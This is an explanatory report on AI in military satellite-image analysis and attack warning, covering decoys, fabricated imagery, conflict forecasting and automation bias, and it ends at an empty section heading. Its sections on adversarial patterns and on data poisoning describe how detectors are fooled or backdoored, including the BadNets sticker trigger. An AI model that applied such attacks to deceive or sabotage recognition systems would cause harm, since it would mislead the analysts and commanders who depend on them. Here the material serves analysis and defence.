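The usual defence against decoys is to check with other sensors. A dummy has no warm engine, its radar echo may look wrong, and several weeks of pictures will show that it never moves. But more expensive decoys also imitate heat and radar echoes, and an agency can't send a second satellite to check every aircraft in a country.

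Even reports of decoys can be false. A picture that spread online in March 2026 appeared to show aircraft shapes painted on the ground in Iran to attract bombs. Soar Atlas' *Spotting Fake Satellite Imagery* (2026) says the picture was generated by AI, and Fact Crescendo's *Iran Did Not Confirm Painted Aircraft Decoys in Viral “Satellite” Images* found no confirmation of the decoys from Iran.

Armies have long used camouflage to make equipment look like its surroundings. Thermal sensors and some radars can reveal vehicles that an optical camera misses under nets or trees, but none of them can see into a tunnel or through a thick concrete roof. Developers can add pictures of half-hidden vehicles to the training data, but annotators must spot the vehicles to label them, so the best-hidden ones may be labelled as empty ground.

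### Patterns that mislead a classifier

Traditional camouflage is meant for human eyes, but researchers have also designed patterns to mislead neural networks. An attacker reverses the training process by keeping the network fixed and adjusting a pattern to increase the network's errors. The result may look like a meaningless coloured patch to a person but stop the software from detecting the object underneath.

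Adversarial attacks have worked many times in laboratories and in some small outdoor trials. In *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector*, Du, Chen and colleagues (2022) put printed patches on or near cars and photographed them from above. The patches made the detector much less effective, although lighting, weather and distance made the attack harder. It should be harder still in satellite images, because when pixels are three metres wide, a truck fills only two or three of them and any fine pattern blurs away. There is no well-documented public case of an army defeating a military detector this way in war.

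Developers can train a network on such patterns, which mainly protects it against patterns similar to those they used. They can also run a second detector of a different design, but a pattern made for one network often works on others. If the pattern prevents the detection, no alert goes out, and an analyst who would probably find a brightly patterned truck suspicious may never open the picture.

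### Corrupted training data

An attacker who can alter the training data can make the model fail without touching the trucks. Data poisoning means adding or changing training examples so that the finished model makes errors that suit the attacker. In the most worrying form, the model works normally until a particular trigger appears in the picture.

*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) describes a laboratory network that recognised American road signs well but classified stop signs as speed-limit signs when a small sticker was present. An ordinary accuracy test would not reveal the fault, because the test pictures have no stickers. When the researchers retrained the network for another task, the trigger still lowered its accuracy. Developers of satellite detectors often start from networks that other people have trained, so they could inherit such a fault without seeing a corrupted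 picture.

No government has publicly confirmed a poisoning attack on a military recognition system. If one succeeded, the victim might not know, and would have little reason to announce it if it did. Attackers do have opportunities to tamper with training data. NGA uses outside contractors to label images, and MilChat's developers took the missile sites in their data from a list that enthusiasts had compiled in public.

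Training data can also be flawed without an enemy tampering with it. Manson told The Wire China that Maven first used volunteers from the armed services to label its images. Their work was inconsistent, and some became so fed up that they scrawled expletives on the pictures.

Agencies can restrict who edits the data, record where each picture and label came from, and have two people label the same sample. These checks catch careless work and crude tampering, but they are less likely to catch a trusted insider who changes a few hundred labels among millions. Retraining removes the resulting fault only if somebody has found the bad examples first.

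### Fabricated satellite images

People have already used fabricated satellite images in war, mainly to influence the public. Early in the 2026 war with Iran, the Tehran Times posted two pictures that supposedly showed an American radar in Qatar before and after an Iranian drone strike. DW's *Fact check* (2026) traced the first to a Google Earth picture of a US naval base in Bahrain, with every vehicle in the same position. The second was an AI-generated alteration of it. AAP's *Fake footage of US-Iran war floods social media* reports that Google's detection tool found a digital watermark in the altered picture. Genuine satellite images showed that Iran had damaged the base in Bahrain, which probably made the fake more believable.

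Making such pictures has become easy. In July 2026 Google added a tool to Google Earth that generated satellite-style images from a typed request, then announced its removal a day later, according to NPR's *Google pauses AI satellite images, after fears of deepfakes in the sky* (2026). Matt Korda had used it to put a fake Russian missile silo next to a real one, as he showed in the Federation of American Scientists' *Google Introduces Deepfake Satellite Imagery* (2026). Google's watermark helps only when somebody checks for it, and other image generators may not add one, so a picture without a watermark could still be fake. Detection software is also imperfect. One tool that DW tried gave 73 per cent confidence that a picture was AI-generated, and DW warns that such tools sometimes flag real pictures as fake.

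Korda thinks these images alone are unlikely to start wars or influence targeting, and expects them to cause panic and confusion instead. That seems right for an agency that receives pictures directly from its own satellites. It can check their provenance (where a file came from and who has handled it), and a digital signature can show that nobody has altered the file since the satellite or ground station signed it. But the signature can't show whether a tank in the picture is real or an inflatable decoy.

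The risk is greater for a small country that buys its images or relies on public ones. Strick (2026), in *OSINT Field Notes #13*, describes a Russian military site near St Petersburg whose buildings were hidden on Yandex Maps under copied squares of trees. Images from other providers revealed the site. A country can make this comparison only if it has access to other providers, and DW notes that many commercial satellite companies restricted access to detailed images during the Iran war.

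Fakes can also weaken true warnings. Jake Godin of the investigative group Bellingcat told NPR that governments would now be more likely to dismiss real satellite images as fake. If Norland's neighbour published pictures of pontoon trucks at the river to win support from its allies, Norland could say that a computer had made them.

### Making a build-up look normal

The hardest deception to detect may involve no false objects or pictures. Before attacking Israel in October 1973, Egypt repeatedly mobilised and held exercises near the Suez Canal. Israeli intelligence analysts saw the final build-up but judged it another exercise. Before testing nuclear weapons in 1998, India hid its preparations from American analysts studying satellite images, partly by keeping the test site looking much as it always did.

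Software that learns what is normal from recent pictures could be easier to mislead. Suppose Norland adds one aircraft a month to its airfield, so that the average rises from 12 to 24 in a year, and the system uses the previous three months as its baseline. By the last month that baseline is 22. Under the simple Poisson model, the chance of counting 24 or more aircraft is then about 36 per cent, compared with about 0.15 per cent under the original baseline of 12. The count therefore looks ordinary, and the force can double without a justified alert.

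Keeping an older baseline alongside the recent one would expose the increase, but it would also trigger repeated alerts about every base that has grown for harmless reasons. Analysts can also look for preparations that an exercise doesn't need, such as emptying civilian hospitals. An adversary can stage some of those too, but the deception takes more resources with each one.

### Are machines easier to fool than people?

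Machines seem easier than people to fool with things that are merely strange. In *Four Battlegrounds*, Scharre (2023) describes a trial by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, in which engineers spent six days training a detector on marines walking about. The marines then tried to reach it undetected. Some turned somersaults, two hid under a cardboard box and one dressed as a fir tree. All eight succeeded, though a human sentry would surely have noticed a box moving across open ground. A trick that works on one copy of a model will generally work on every other copy, and an adversary who obtains a copy can practise on it in private.

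People miss things that software catches, however. In one case in Manson's book, an analyst took 40 seconds to notice a shepherd walking into the view of a drone that was about to strike. Maven, tested afterwards on the same video, detected him in less than a second. During a raid in Maven's early days, an algorithm detected someone hiding in bushes whom no one watching had seen. These are anecdotes, and they come without a count of the people Maven missed. But human errors can also be grave. Kraus notes that American forces killed ten civilians in a drone strike in Kabul in 2021 without using Maven.

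The human test in *Humanity's First Exam*, which involved no deliberate deception, is the closest thing to a controlled comparison between people and models. Individual people got 90.8 per cent of the questions right, while the best models got 96 to 98 per cent on a single try. The people answered only one question from each group, and the researchers had already removed questions that fewer than three in four people could solve, which should have raised the human score.

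People and models also found different things hard. Across 19 kinds of task, the better people did, the worse models tended to do (a correlation of −0.64). People were most accurate on pictures, where the models were weakest. Questions that all four human testers solved were no easier for the models than questions that one tester got wrong. An analyst therefore can't assume that a picture that looks easy is safe to leave to the software.

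A person and a model make different mistakes, so together they should catch more than either alone, as long as the person doesn't simply accept the model's answer. A good decoy or a well-staged exercise can still deceive both. An analyst who opens only the flagged pictures can correct false alarms but not misses, so an agency that wants the full benefit must also have people check some of the pictures in which the software found nothing.

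## Can AI tell from images and other data that an attack is coming?

Even a perfect detector would show only what an adversary could do. Predicting an attack also requires forecasting a decision by a few people, who can postpone it, reverse it or hide it from their own generals, and the images may look much the same whatever they decide.

Suppose analysts think Norland is equally likely to be planning an attack on its neighbour or bluffing to frighten it into a concession. Then tanks appear at the border. The chance of seeing them is perhaps 95 per cent if Norland is planning an attack and perhaps 90 per cent if it is bluffing, because a bluff needs visible tanks too. The tanks therefore raise the probability of an attack only from 50 per cent to about 51.

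Suppose the analysts learn instead that Norland has sent stocks of blood to its field hospitals. If 60 per cent of real attackers would do this but only 15 per cent of bluffers, the probability of an attack rises from 50 per cent to 80 per cent. These figures are invented, but the most useful signs are generally preparations that a bluffer could skip. Many of them, including sending blood, don't show up in satellite images.

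### Ukraine, 2022

In the spring of 2021 Russia massed more than 100,000 troops near Ukraine, then announced they were going home. In November commercial satellite images showed a new build-up. By early December American officials had told reporters that Russia might attack with up to 175,000 troops early in 2022. On 15 February 2022 Russia said some units were returning to base, but satellite images from the same week showed a new pontoon bridge in Belarus, a few kilometres from the Ukrainian border. Russia invaded on 24 February.

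Governments could all see the army, but they disagreed about what it was for. The United States and Britain warned publicly of an invasion, partly because they had secret intelligence about Russia's plans. French and German intelligence doubted that Vladimir Putin would invade. The head of the French armed forces, General Thierry Burkhard, told Le Monde afterwards that his services had thought that conquering Ukraine would have a monstrous cost and that Russia had other options.

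The French were largely right about how damaging an invasion would be for Russia, but they assumed Putin saw it the same way. A better detector could not have corrected that mistake. Software that learned from Russia's past behaviour might even have reinforced it, since the build-up less than a year earlier had ended without an invasion.

Images were more decisive in the last hours. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute in California had studied a radar image of Russian units near Belgorod, close to the border. Before dawn on 24 February they saw a traffic jam on Google Maps on the road from there towards Ukraine, and concluded that the army was moving. Public data had provided a good tactical warning, but too late for it to serve as a strategic warning.

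### Israel, 1973

Israeli intelligence analysts also saw the forces that were about to attack. They believed that Egypt would not go to war until it had aircraft or missiles that could strike deep inside Israel, and that Syria would not fight without Egypt. This belief came from good sources and had once been correct, but President Anwar Sadat had since decided to attack without those weapons.

In the spring of 1973 Israel called up some of its forces in response to an alarm, and no war came. On 4 October a reconnaissance aircraft photographed the Suez Canal, and the pictures showed the largest Egyptian build-up there so far. The Soviet Union was meanwhile flying its advisers' families out of Egypt and Syria. On 5 October Israeli military intelligence listed many of the signs in a report but still judged the probability of war to be low. That night a spy close to Sadat warned that the attack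 would come the next day. It began at about two in the afternoon on 6 October, when Israel had only just started to mobilise its reserves.

An image-recognition system would have counted more of the same things the analysts were already counting. If its developers had trained it on the previous year's images, it would have classified the build-up as normal because Egypt had held repeated exercises. The evacuation of the families was harder to explain as part of an exercise. A system that also read flight records might have given the evacuation more weight, but someone would still have had to abandon a theory that had been right for years.

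### What the 2025 study found

*Applying AI to Strategic Warning* (Balakrishnan, Knack and Clancy, 2025), the fullest public review of whether AI can give better warning, concluded that no AI system at the time could predict geopolitical flashpoints reliably and consistently. The review came from the Special Competitive Studies Project, a Washington think tank, and a security centre at Britain's Alan Turing Institute. They reviewed three years of research and examined commercial tools. They also held a workshop and interviewed American and British government officials, academics and suppliers, mostly in late 2024.

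Existing models fall into three groups, and those that make more specific predictions give less notice. The first group gives each country a risk score, often for a year or more ahead. These scores can be correct without being much use, because most policymakers already know, for example, that Niger is less stable than Denmark. The second group forecasts the outcome of an event that people already expect, such as an election, some weeks or months ahead. The third predicts where something will happen, but usually only about a week ahead and within a small area such as the Taiwan Strait.

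The first obstacle is scarce and inconsistent data. Wars are rare, and each breaks out for somewhat different reasons, whereas weather forecasters can learn about cyclones from ordinary storms, which are common and obey the same physics. Most collections of conflict cases contain a few dozen to a few hundred examples; according to the study, tens of thousands would be preferable. Researchers have also recorded far less about crises that calmed down, so a model has little data from which to learn how they differ from crises that escalated. One academic quoted in the study said that current systems tend to "fight the last war" in their training data.

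Individual decisions are the other obstacle. Leaders act on impulse or change their minds, and some deceive others, so even very good secret intelligence may not reveal what they intend. Some people who matter aren't leaders. The study gives the example of the Tunisian fruit seller whose self-immolation set off the Arab Spring. No agency would have thought to watch him. Balakrishnan and colleagues compare the realistic aim to tracking dry wood and predicting how a fire would spread, without knowing when somebody will strike the match.

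The study did not run the tools on a common set of questions, so its conclusion is the informed judgement of the researchers and the people they interviewed. A Swiss government review reached a similar conclusion. *Machine Learning for Intelligence* (Voutaz, 2025) reports that conflicts often stay at a low level for a long time before a sudden event that current methods struggle to predict. It compares three early-warning systems' monthly forecasts for three countries in 2020 with the deaths that followed, and finds that the forecasts changed too little to match what happened.

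One passage of the 2025 study is more positive, citing Raven Sentry in Afghanistan and Rhombus Power's work on Ukraine as evidence of AI's "clear advantages". The study cites one press article for each example and gives no accuracy figures.

### Raven Sentry

Raven Sentry was a US military system that estimated the risk of Taliban attacks on towns and district centres. American officers began building it with outside engineers in 2019, as troops and analysts were leaving Afghanistan. It used commercial satellite images, weather data, news and social media reports, and records of past attacks.

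The best-known result comes from Colonel Thomas Spahr, an intelligence officer who had served in Afghanistan. In 2024 he reported in the US Army journal Parameters that the system had reached 70 per cent accuracy by October 2020, about as good as human analysts but much faster. According to The Economist, this meant that an attack followed about 70 per cent of the predictions that the system rated most probable.

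The figure measures precision, the share of warnings that proved correct. It doesn't count the attacks the system missed, and it is hard to interpret without knowing how often each place was attacked anyway. If the Taliban attacked a district in half of all weeks, warnings issued at random would be right half the time. The comparison with analysts also comes from an insider and isn't backed by a published test in which the system and the analysts forecast the same attacks.

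The claim is still fairly believable, because the system made its forecasts before the attacks and the Taliban attacked often enough for it to learn from. But the result carries over poorly to invasions because it depended on those frequent attacks. A model can learn from hundreds of raids how the season or the phase of the moon affects the next one, but there may be no past invasions by Norland for it to learn from.

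### Rhombus Power

Rhombus Power, a Californian company that sells AI analysis to the US government, told the Associated Press in 2024 that its system had predicted Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine four months in advance, with 80 per cent certainty. The public accounts don't include the data behind this figure, the exact wording of the forecast or the system's predictions about other crises.

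A warning four months before the invasion would have come in late October 2021, about when American intelligence officials presented their own warning to President Biden, so the system does not seem to have warned of the attack before people did. It may have used only open data, which would be impressive, but outsiders can't check this.

Even a well-documented forecast of one war would reveal little about the forecaster's accuracy, because checking a stated probability takes many forecasts. Companies that predicted correctly are also more likely to talk to reporters about it, even if they were just lucky. If 20 companies had tossed a coin in October 2021 to predict whether Russia would invade Ukraine, about ten would have been right.

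### Russian satellites before the invasion

The third claim comes with much more detail. *Applying Deep Learning to Anomaly Detection of Russian Satellite Activity* describes the search of orbital data that flagged a student satellite from Samara. The researchers used public tracking records for 2,544 Russian objects and trained a separate neural network for each one. Each network was an autoencoder, which compressed the six numbers that describe an orbit into five and then rebuilt the six from those five. If the rebuilt orbit differed too much from the recorded one, the researchers counted the record as an anomaly.

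| Period | Share of records with an anomaly |
|---|---|
| 24 February to 23 August 2021 (baseline) | 0.19% |
| 24 August 2021 to 24 February 2022 (before the invasion) | 3.01% |
| The two years after the invasion | 27.83% |

The researchers calculate that chance is very unlikely to explain the increase from 0.19 to 3.01 per cent. But the networks were trained on data from the four years up to 23 August 2021, which included the baseline records but not the later ones. A network usually rebuilds its training data more accurately than new data, so some increase would be likely even if Russia had changed nothing.

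The monthly figures fit this explanation. Anomalies jumped from 671 in August 2021 to 4,297 in September, the first full month after the training data ended. The researchers interpret the continued rise after the invasion as wartime activity, but it could also mean that orbits drifted further from the ones the networks were trained on. The sun was also growing more active in those years, which thickens the upper atmosphere and slows low satellites.

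The paper's chosen network had an F1 score of 76 per cent, but the "correct answers" it was tested against were statistical outliers, meaning values far outside the usual range for that satellite. The score therefore measures how well the network agreed with a simple rule, not how well it detected preparations for war. An older and simpler method scored almost the same.

A fairer test would repeat the work with training data ending in August 2019, when no invasion was coming, or with another country's satellites. If anomalies rose just as sharply, the increase before the war would not be a sign of the invasion. The researchers propose studying other conflicts and military exercises. The paper shows that its networks flagged more orbits before the war, but not that Russia moved satellites because of it.

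### Why a pattern found afterwards is weaker evidence

Researchers who study a past war know which country attacked and when. This can affect which data and period they choose and how they define an anomaly, often without their meaning to favour a result. Suppose a team examines 100 unrelated measures of Russian activity, from satellite orbits to fuel prices, and each has a 5 per cent chance of looking unusual in any half-year. Luck alone gives the team a 99 per cent chance of finding at least one unusual measure in the half-year before the invasion. The team should expect to find about five, all of which would look like warnings to someone who knew that an invasion followed.

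A forecaster who commits in advance has to state what will happen, by when and with what probability, and can't drop the forecasts that fail. Forecasts for quiet months count as well, so the record includes false alarms.

Language models are also hard to test on past events, because their training data may include accounts of what happened. The 2025 study suggests testing whether systems could have foreseen Pearl Harbor or the attacks of 11 September 2001, but current language models have been trained on text about both. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a synthesis of 11 analyses by the forecasting platform Metaculus, cites an experiment in which telling models to ignore the outcome was a poor substitute for using models that had no information about it. Search tools can also reveal the answer by returning articles written after the date of the supposed forecast. The synthesis casts doubt on several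 earlier claims that AI had matched the best human forecasters, because they relied on questions whose answers were already known.

### AI forecasters catch up with the best people

AI's live forecasts have improved quickly since the 2025 study. Metaculus compares a team of the best AI systems with a team of professional forecasters on the same questions, before anyone knows the answers. A score of zero means a tie, and a negative score means the professionals won. The AI team scored −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that it scored −1.25 in spring 2026 and −0.26 in summer. The summer gap is far too small to show that the team of ten professionals was better, although four of them individually beat every AI system.

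AI systems have also done well on ForecastBench, a test that includes "superforecasters", people with exceptional forecasting records. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported in July 2026 that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from them. For the first time, one system ranked above the superforecasters' median on prediction-market questions, which often concern one-off events.

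Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the human forecasts in this comparison date from 2024, while the AI systems keep improving. Good Judgment has an interest in the answer because it sells human forecasts, but the institute acknowledges the same weakness. In the Metaculus test, people and machines forecast at the same time, and the two were again nearly level. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026) reported that in September an AI system won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time.

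Robert de Neufville, a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, doubted in 2025 that language models could compete at forecasting. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) explains why he changed his mind. An AI system can do a week of his research in half an hour, so it can look up how often similar events have happened instead of relying on judgement as a person would. It can also read obscure sources, such as Ethiopian election results in Amharic. This partly addresses the problem of scarce data raised in the study, because a language model can draw on history and news in many languages as well as a table of past wars.

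But a system could top a forecasting leaderboard, which averages scores over hundreds of questions, and still miss every surprise attack. Forecasters often use the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't), so lower is better. Suppose an attack comes in one week out of 1,000. A forecaster who always puts the chance at zero scores 0.001, and one who predicts every week perfectly scores 0. In October 2025 the gap on ForecastBench between superforecasters and a leading language model was 0.02, which is 20 times the gap between these two forecasters.

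Predicting attacks as well as the best human analysts is a limited achievement. Experienced analysts with access to secret intelligence disagreed about whether Russia would invade Ukraine until the invasion began.

### Tests on wars

A more direct test of forecasting violence gave poor results, though it used old models. *The Limits of LLM Forecasting* (Nemkova, 2026) tested whether two models from 2024, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, could predict if deaths in a conflict would rise more than 30 per cent above their recent level in a given 30-day period. The test covered 660 of these periods in 22 countries. Llama predicted escalation every time for the seven countries with the least English-language media coverage relative to their violence. GPT-4o never predicted escalation for Belarus, Iran, Israel or Poland, so it missed all five escalations there, including the one in Israel in October 2023.

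A simple statistical formula that used only recent figures on violence identified all five, but it also produced about 17 false alarms. Its overall F1 was 40 per cent, against 33 for GPT-4o and 37 for Llama. However, the language models had received only the country's name and the dates, which were much less informative than the figures used in the formula. When Nemkova gave the models recent counts of violent events, GPT-4o identified three of the five cases but did worse overall, with an F1 of 17 per cent. The test is good evidence against asking an older chatbot for a conflict forecast, but it shows little about newer systems that search for news and combine several models.

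*When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026) tested newer models on the 2026 war with Iran, which could not have been in their training data. It gave the models only the news published up to each of 11 moments between 27 February and 6 March, and asked 42 questions whose answers could later be checked. At several early points, some models predicted escalation before the fighting began. The models were more reliable on economics and supplies than on politics with many players and ambiguous signals, and the politics matters most for judging a leader's intentions.

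Li and colleagues picked these moments after the war had started, partly by asking people in the region which ones they remembered. All 11 therefore come from a crisis that turned into a war. A model that predicts escalation whenever the news is tense would do well on the first few, and the study includes no tense weeks that ended peacefully, where such a model would be wrong.

Most public forecasting contests also ask about events that the forecast won't affect. A government facing Norland would want to know how calling up its reservists would change the chance of an attack. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, lists such conditional questions among the remaining challenges for AI forecasters and writes that researchers still need to learn how far AI forecasters' success carries over to unusual kinds of question. Conditional forecasts are hard to score because nobody will see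 what Norland would have done had the government chosen differently.

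## Do analysts and decision-makers catch the machine's errors?

People catch many of a model's errors when they look at the picture and have time to think, but fewer when they are busy or when the software has nearly always been right. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking. The opposite error, algorithm aversion, is rejecting a machine's advice despite good evidence that it is more reliable than one's own judgement.

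People have died both when operators rejected a machine's correct output and when they relied on its faulty output. In 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people on board. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), the ship's combat system had correctly identified the airliner as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. In 2003 American Patriot missile units had two accidents that killed three people. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) attributes them partly to faults in the missiles' automated tracking and identification, and partly to an established practice of defaulting to the automated settings.

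Automation bias can make people act wrongly or fail to act. An analyst who reports a fuel truck as a missile launcher because the software labelled it that way makes an error of commission. An analyst who doesn't look at Norland's pontoon depot because no alert has arrived makes an error of omission. In warning work, errors of omission are probably harder to correct because nothing prompts anyone to look again.

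### Why busy people check less

An analyst can accept a detection in a second, but checking it may mean finding last month's picture, asking for a sharper one and looking up whether Norland has announced an exercise. If she gets 60 alerts in an eight-hour shift, she has eight minutes for each, but if she gets 480, she has one minute and must accept or dismiss most of them without checking them. Horowitz and Kahn proposed no new hypotheses about the effects of time pressure and difficult tasks because they regard those effects as already well documented.

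People also check a machine less when it has a good track record. Kahn and colleagues cite a review of earlier experiments in which people made significantly more of these errors with constantly accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. More errors can therefore get through with a better model.

| | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong detections per 1,000 | 100 | 20 |
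| Share of them that the reviewer catches | 90% | 30% |
| Wrong detections that get through | 10 | 14 |

The newer model makes a fifth as many errors, but its reviewer has stopped checking the output closely. It makes sense to keep the newer model and keep the reviewer alert, for instance by mixing known errors into the queue.

Time pressure depends partly on staffing. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war with Iran. Reviewing each target for ten minutes would take about 167 hours, or one eight-hour shift for 21 people. Former officials told O'Connor that the AI systems had largely worked as programmed, and that the people using them may be unable to keep up.

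### Experiments with the public and with cadets

Horowitz and Kahn ran the largest experiment on trust in AI identification. They surveyed 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants identified aircraft in a military scenario, received advice from either an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. This design can reveal both too much trust, when someone gives up a right answer for wrong advice, and too little, when someone keeps a wrong answer despite right advice.

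Horowitz and Kahn predicted that a little knowledge of AI would be more dangerous than none or a lot, and their results supported this. People with the least experience of AI were slightly more likely to distrust the algorithm. Those with a little more tended to rely on it too much, and this tendency levelled off among the most experienced. Reliance also varied with the difficulty of the task, people's general trust in AI, and whether the researchers had described the adviser as highly competent. A supplier's description of its product may therefore affect how carefully analysts check it.

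The experiment compared different people at one point in time, so it can't show that a short course would make a wary analyst too trusting. But it gives agencies a reason to test how their training affects people's judgement rather than assume that any amount helps.

Horowitz and Kahn argued that members of the public were a fair substitute for the military personnel who do such work, because there was no reason to expect the two groups to differ in their ability to identify aircraft. Their later study with Samotin gives some reason to doubt this. In May 2025 the researchers ran the same experiment on cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point, comparing 236 cadets with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey.

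West Point cadets were less prone to automation bias than the public, and their trust matched the algorithm's reliability better. There was good reason to expect this, because West Point teaches all its cadets about AI and they expect to use such systems where mistakes kill. There was also good reason to expect the opposite, because officers prepare for fast-moving battles and might learn to rely on machines.

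Kahn and colleagues call their findings limited and say they can't prove that the training made the difference. The two groups also answered at least two years apart, and chatbots became familiar to almost everyone in that time, which may explain some of the gap. Fewer than half of the 529 cadets invited completed the survey, and the typical cadet took 12 minutes. The results are encouraging about young officers' attitudes, but they provide little evidence of how well a tired specialist catches errors eight hours into a night shift, with a hundred alerts waiting.

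### A picture or only a label

Reviewers who can see the picture can remove nearly all of a detector's false alarms, as novices did in the Missouri missile-site study, spending little more than a second on each place. The analyst who checked the alert from Norland's airfield caught a fuel truck, a duplicate box and ten unfamiliar tankers because she had a sharp picture. If she had received only the line "24 aircraft, usual number 12", she could not have noticed any of them. She could still have asked whether the count fitted other reports, but she would have had to request the picture to find out whether the software had counted correctly.

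Designers can help reviewers by showing them what influenced the model. *Ethical Considerations for the Military Use of Artificial Intelligence in Visual Reconnaissance* (Anneken, Burkart and colleagues, 2025) sketches a screen for a submarine's periscope camera. In the example, the software can't classify a boat as military or civilian, so the screen displays a request for the user's help. A heatmap, which colours the parts of a picture that most affected the result, then shows that a harpoon had raised the score for "military". The user can see that the boat is a fishing boat. A similar design for guarding a military camp lets an officer click on a detection to see close-up video.

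These designs come from employees of the sensor maker Hensoldt and the German research institute Fraunhofer IOSB, and they still need to be tested with users under pressure. The warning also works only if the confidence score falls when the model is likely to be wrong. In the Air Force test described earlier, the model was right about a quarter of the time but its confidence score was 90 per cent, so a low-confidence warning would never have appeared.

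Even a reviewer with a clear picture and plenty of time can't always see what matters. A picture can show a vehicle on a road, but seldom who is in it. It can show a building, but the reviewer may depend on a database to know what the building is for. If the database is wrong, looking harder at the picture may not help unless the reviewer has a reason to doubt the entry.

### How the uncertainty reaches leaders

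By the time a detection reaches a minister, several people have usually summarised it, and its caveats can get lost along the way. British intelligence had this problem before it used much AI. The 2004 Butler Review found that several key judgements on Iraq's weapons did not properly reflect the limits of the underlying intelligence.

Britain's Joint Intelligence Organisation and GCHQ commissioned the Alan Turing Institute to study how analysts should present results based partly on AI. For *AI and Strategic Decision-Making*, Hughes, Carter and colleagues (2024) questioned 30 analysts, assessment staff and other officials in interviews and focus groups. They then ran an exercise in which 16 senior officials responded to invented output from an AI classification system in a scenario about election security.

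The officials were more suspicious of the AI than of ordinary intelligence sources. All of them were uncomfortable with results that nobody could explain, and they wanted other sources to confirm them. They trusted AI more to identify an event than to determine its cause. They considered an AI result a good reason to investigate but not enough, by itself, for high-stakes action. Officials with technical knowledge led the discussion, which shut others out of parts of it. One official said of their own ignorance of AI, "I just didn't feel confident enough to make a decision."

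This seems to conflict with the fear that people will believe whatever the machine tells them. However, the officials knew that the exercise was about AI and that researchers were watching them, which probably made them more careful. Hughes and colleagues acknowledge that observation may have changed their behaviour. The exercise also shows only how much the officials trusted the system, not whether they could tell its right answers from its wrong ones. Automation bias may be more likely among lower-level analysts, who handle hundreds of routine detections.

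The study proposes simplifying the technical information in stages. The analyst would start with detailed measures, such as precision and recall at different thresholds and the origin of the training data. She would reduce these to the model's accuracy and its consistency over time, and then to a single rating of "statistical confidence". She would use that rating to help choose words from the Probability Yardstick, the British scale that ties phrases such as "highly likely" to ranges of probability. Leaders would see those words and could request a technical annex.

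A single rating is easy to read, but it can hide important limits on a detector's accuracy. Suppose a detector is right 95 per cent of the time in summer pictures of Norland, but nobody has tested it on snow. It would earn a high rating, even though its summer record is almost no use for judging its accuracy in February. If that caveat is in an annex, only a minister who knows to ask for it will see it. It would be safer to put caveats in the main text, for example: "The software counted 22 aircraft. An analyst has checked the picture and agrees. We have no evidence of an order to attack." This wording also stops readers from interpreting a score of 0.94 for "aircraft" as a 94 per cent chance of war.

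Hughes and colleagues warn of anchoring, in which people give too much weight to the first thing they learn. If an automated report predicts an imminent attack, leaders may stay alarmed even after analysts judge the risk to be lower. Checking the report before leaders see it reduces this danger, but manual checks can use up the time the software saved.

For leaders with little technical knowledge, the study recommends basic training and short, optional expert briefings just before high-stakes decisions. It doesn't recommend mentioning every use of AI. The people interviewed generally thought that a final report need only mention that AI was used, since the analyst remains responsible for judging the model's limits. Even that mention could distract the reader if the software played only a small part, and details about a tool can lead people to give it more weight than other sources.

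### NGA's label for products no human has touched

In some cases there is no responsible analyst between the machine and the leader. NGA now distributes some products that software has made from start to finish. In June 2025 its director at the time, Frank Whitworth, said these products have a border labeled "machine-generated GEOINT". Freedberg (2025) reported that the label, which software fills in, also shows which steps the software performed, such as interpreting the image or distributing the result. NGA would not release the label's template.

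Whitworth said that commanders, the defence secretary and the president needed to know this to judge the product and ask further questions. He believed NGA was the first US intelligence agency to use such a label routinely. He also said that in targeting, warning and the safety of navigation, a model may need to be "humble enough to accept that a human needs to double check."

The label is useful because it stops readers from assuming that an analyst has looked at the picture. But it doesn't show how often machine-made products are wrong. A wary reader may ignore an accurate product, and a reader who sees the label every morning may stop noticing it. An error rate for similar pictures would be more useful, if NGA has one. The agency has published no test of whether the label changes what readers do.

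### A vehicle near Barisha, 2019

Most public evidence about how people review the machine's output in real operations comes from strikes that went wrong. The sample is skewed because there is no news story when a reviewer rejects a bad detection. These cases also concern targeting rather than warning, but the step in which a person accepts or rejects the output is similar.

During the 2019 raid in Syria on the leader of Islamic State, Maven detected a vehicle that people had missed. The vehicle was about 300 metres from the compound that special forces were raiding, and most American surveillance was trained on the compound. Shabibi reported the case in The Intercept in November 2026, in collaboration with Airwars, a group that monitors civilian harm. The Airwars version, *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), explains that Maven's role first became public in Katrina Manson's book that year.

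The claim that Maven found the vehicle rests on one journalist's reporting. Neither version includes what the ground commander saw before ordering the strike, how long the decision took, or whether anyone tried to find out who was inside. It is therefore impossible to tell whether the error came from automation bias or whether the commander would have made the same mistake about a vehicle spotted by a person. Either way, without the detection, the commander might never have had to decide whether to strike.

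The US military rejected the survivor's claim of harm, then opened a second review in response to an NPR investigation. It has never released the results of that review.

Shabibi also compared American strikes in Somalia in the two years before and after Maven arrived there in December 2017. According to Bot Mutiny's summary, *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), strikes rose from 64 to 153 and the minimum number of civilians killed from 25 to 79. Much of the increase in deaths comes from the larger number of strikes, but deaths per strike also rose by about a third, from 0.39 to 0.52. The figures don't support the idea that Maven made strikes safer, but they don't show that it made them more dangerous either, because President Trump had loosened the rules for strikes in part of Somalia shortly before Maven arrived. The number of strikes in which Maven helped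 is still classified.

### A school in Minab, 2026

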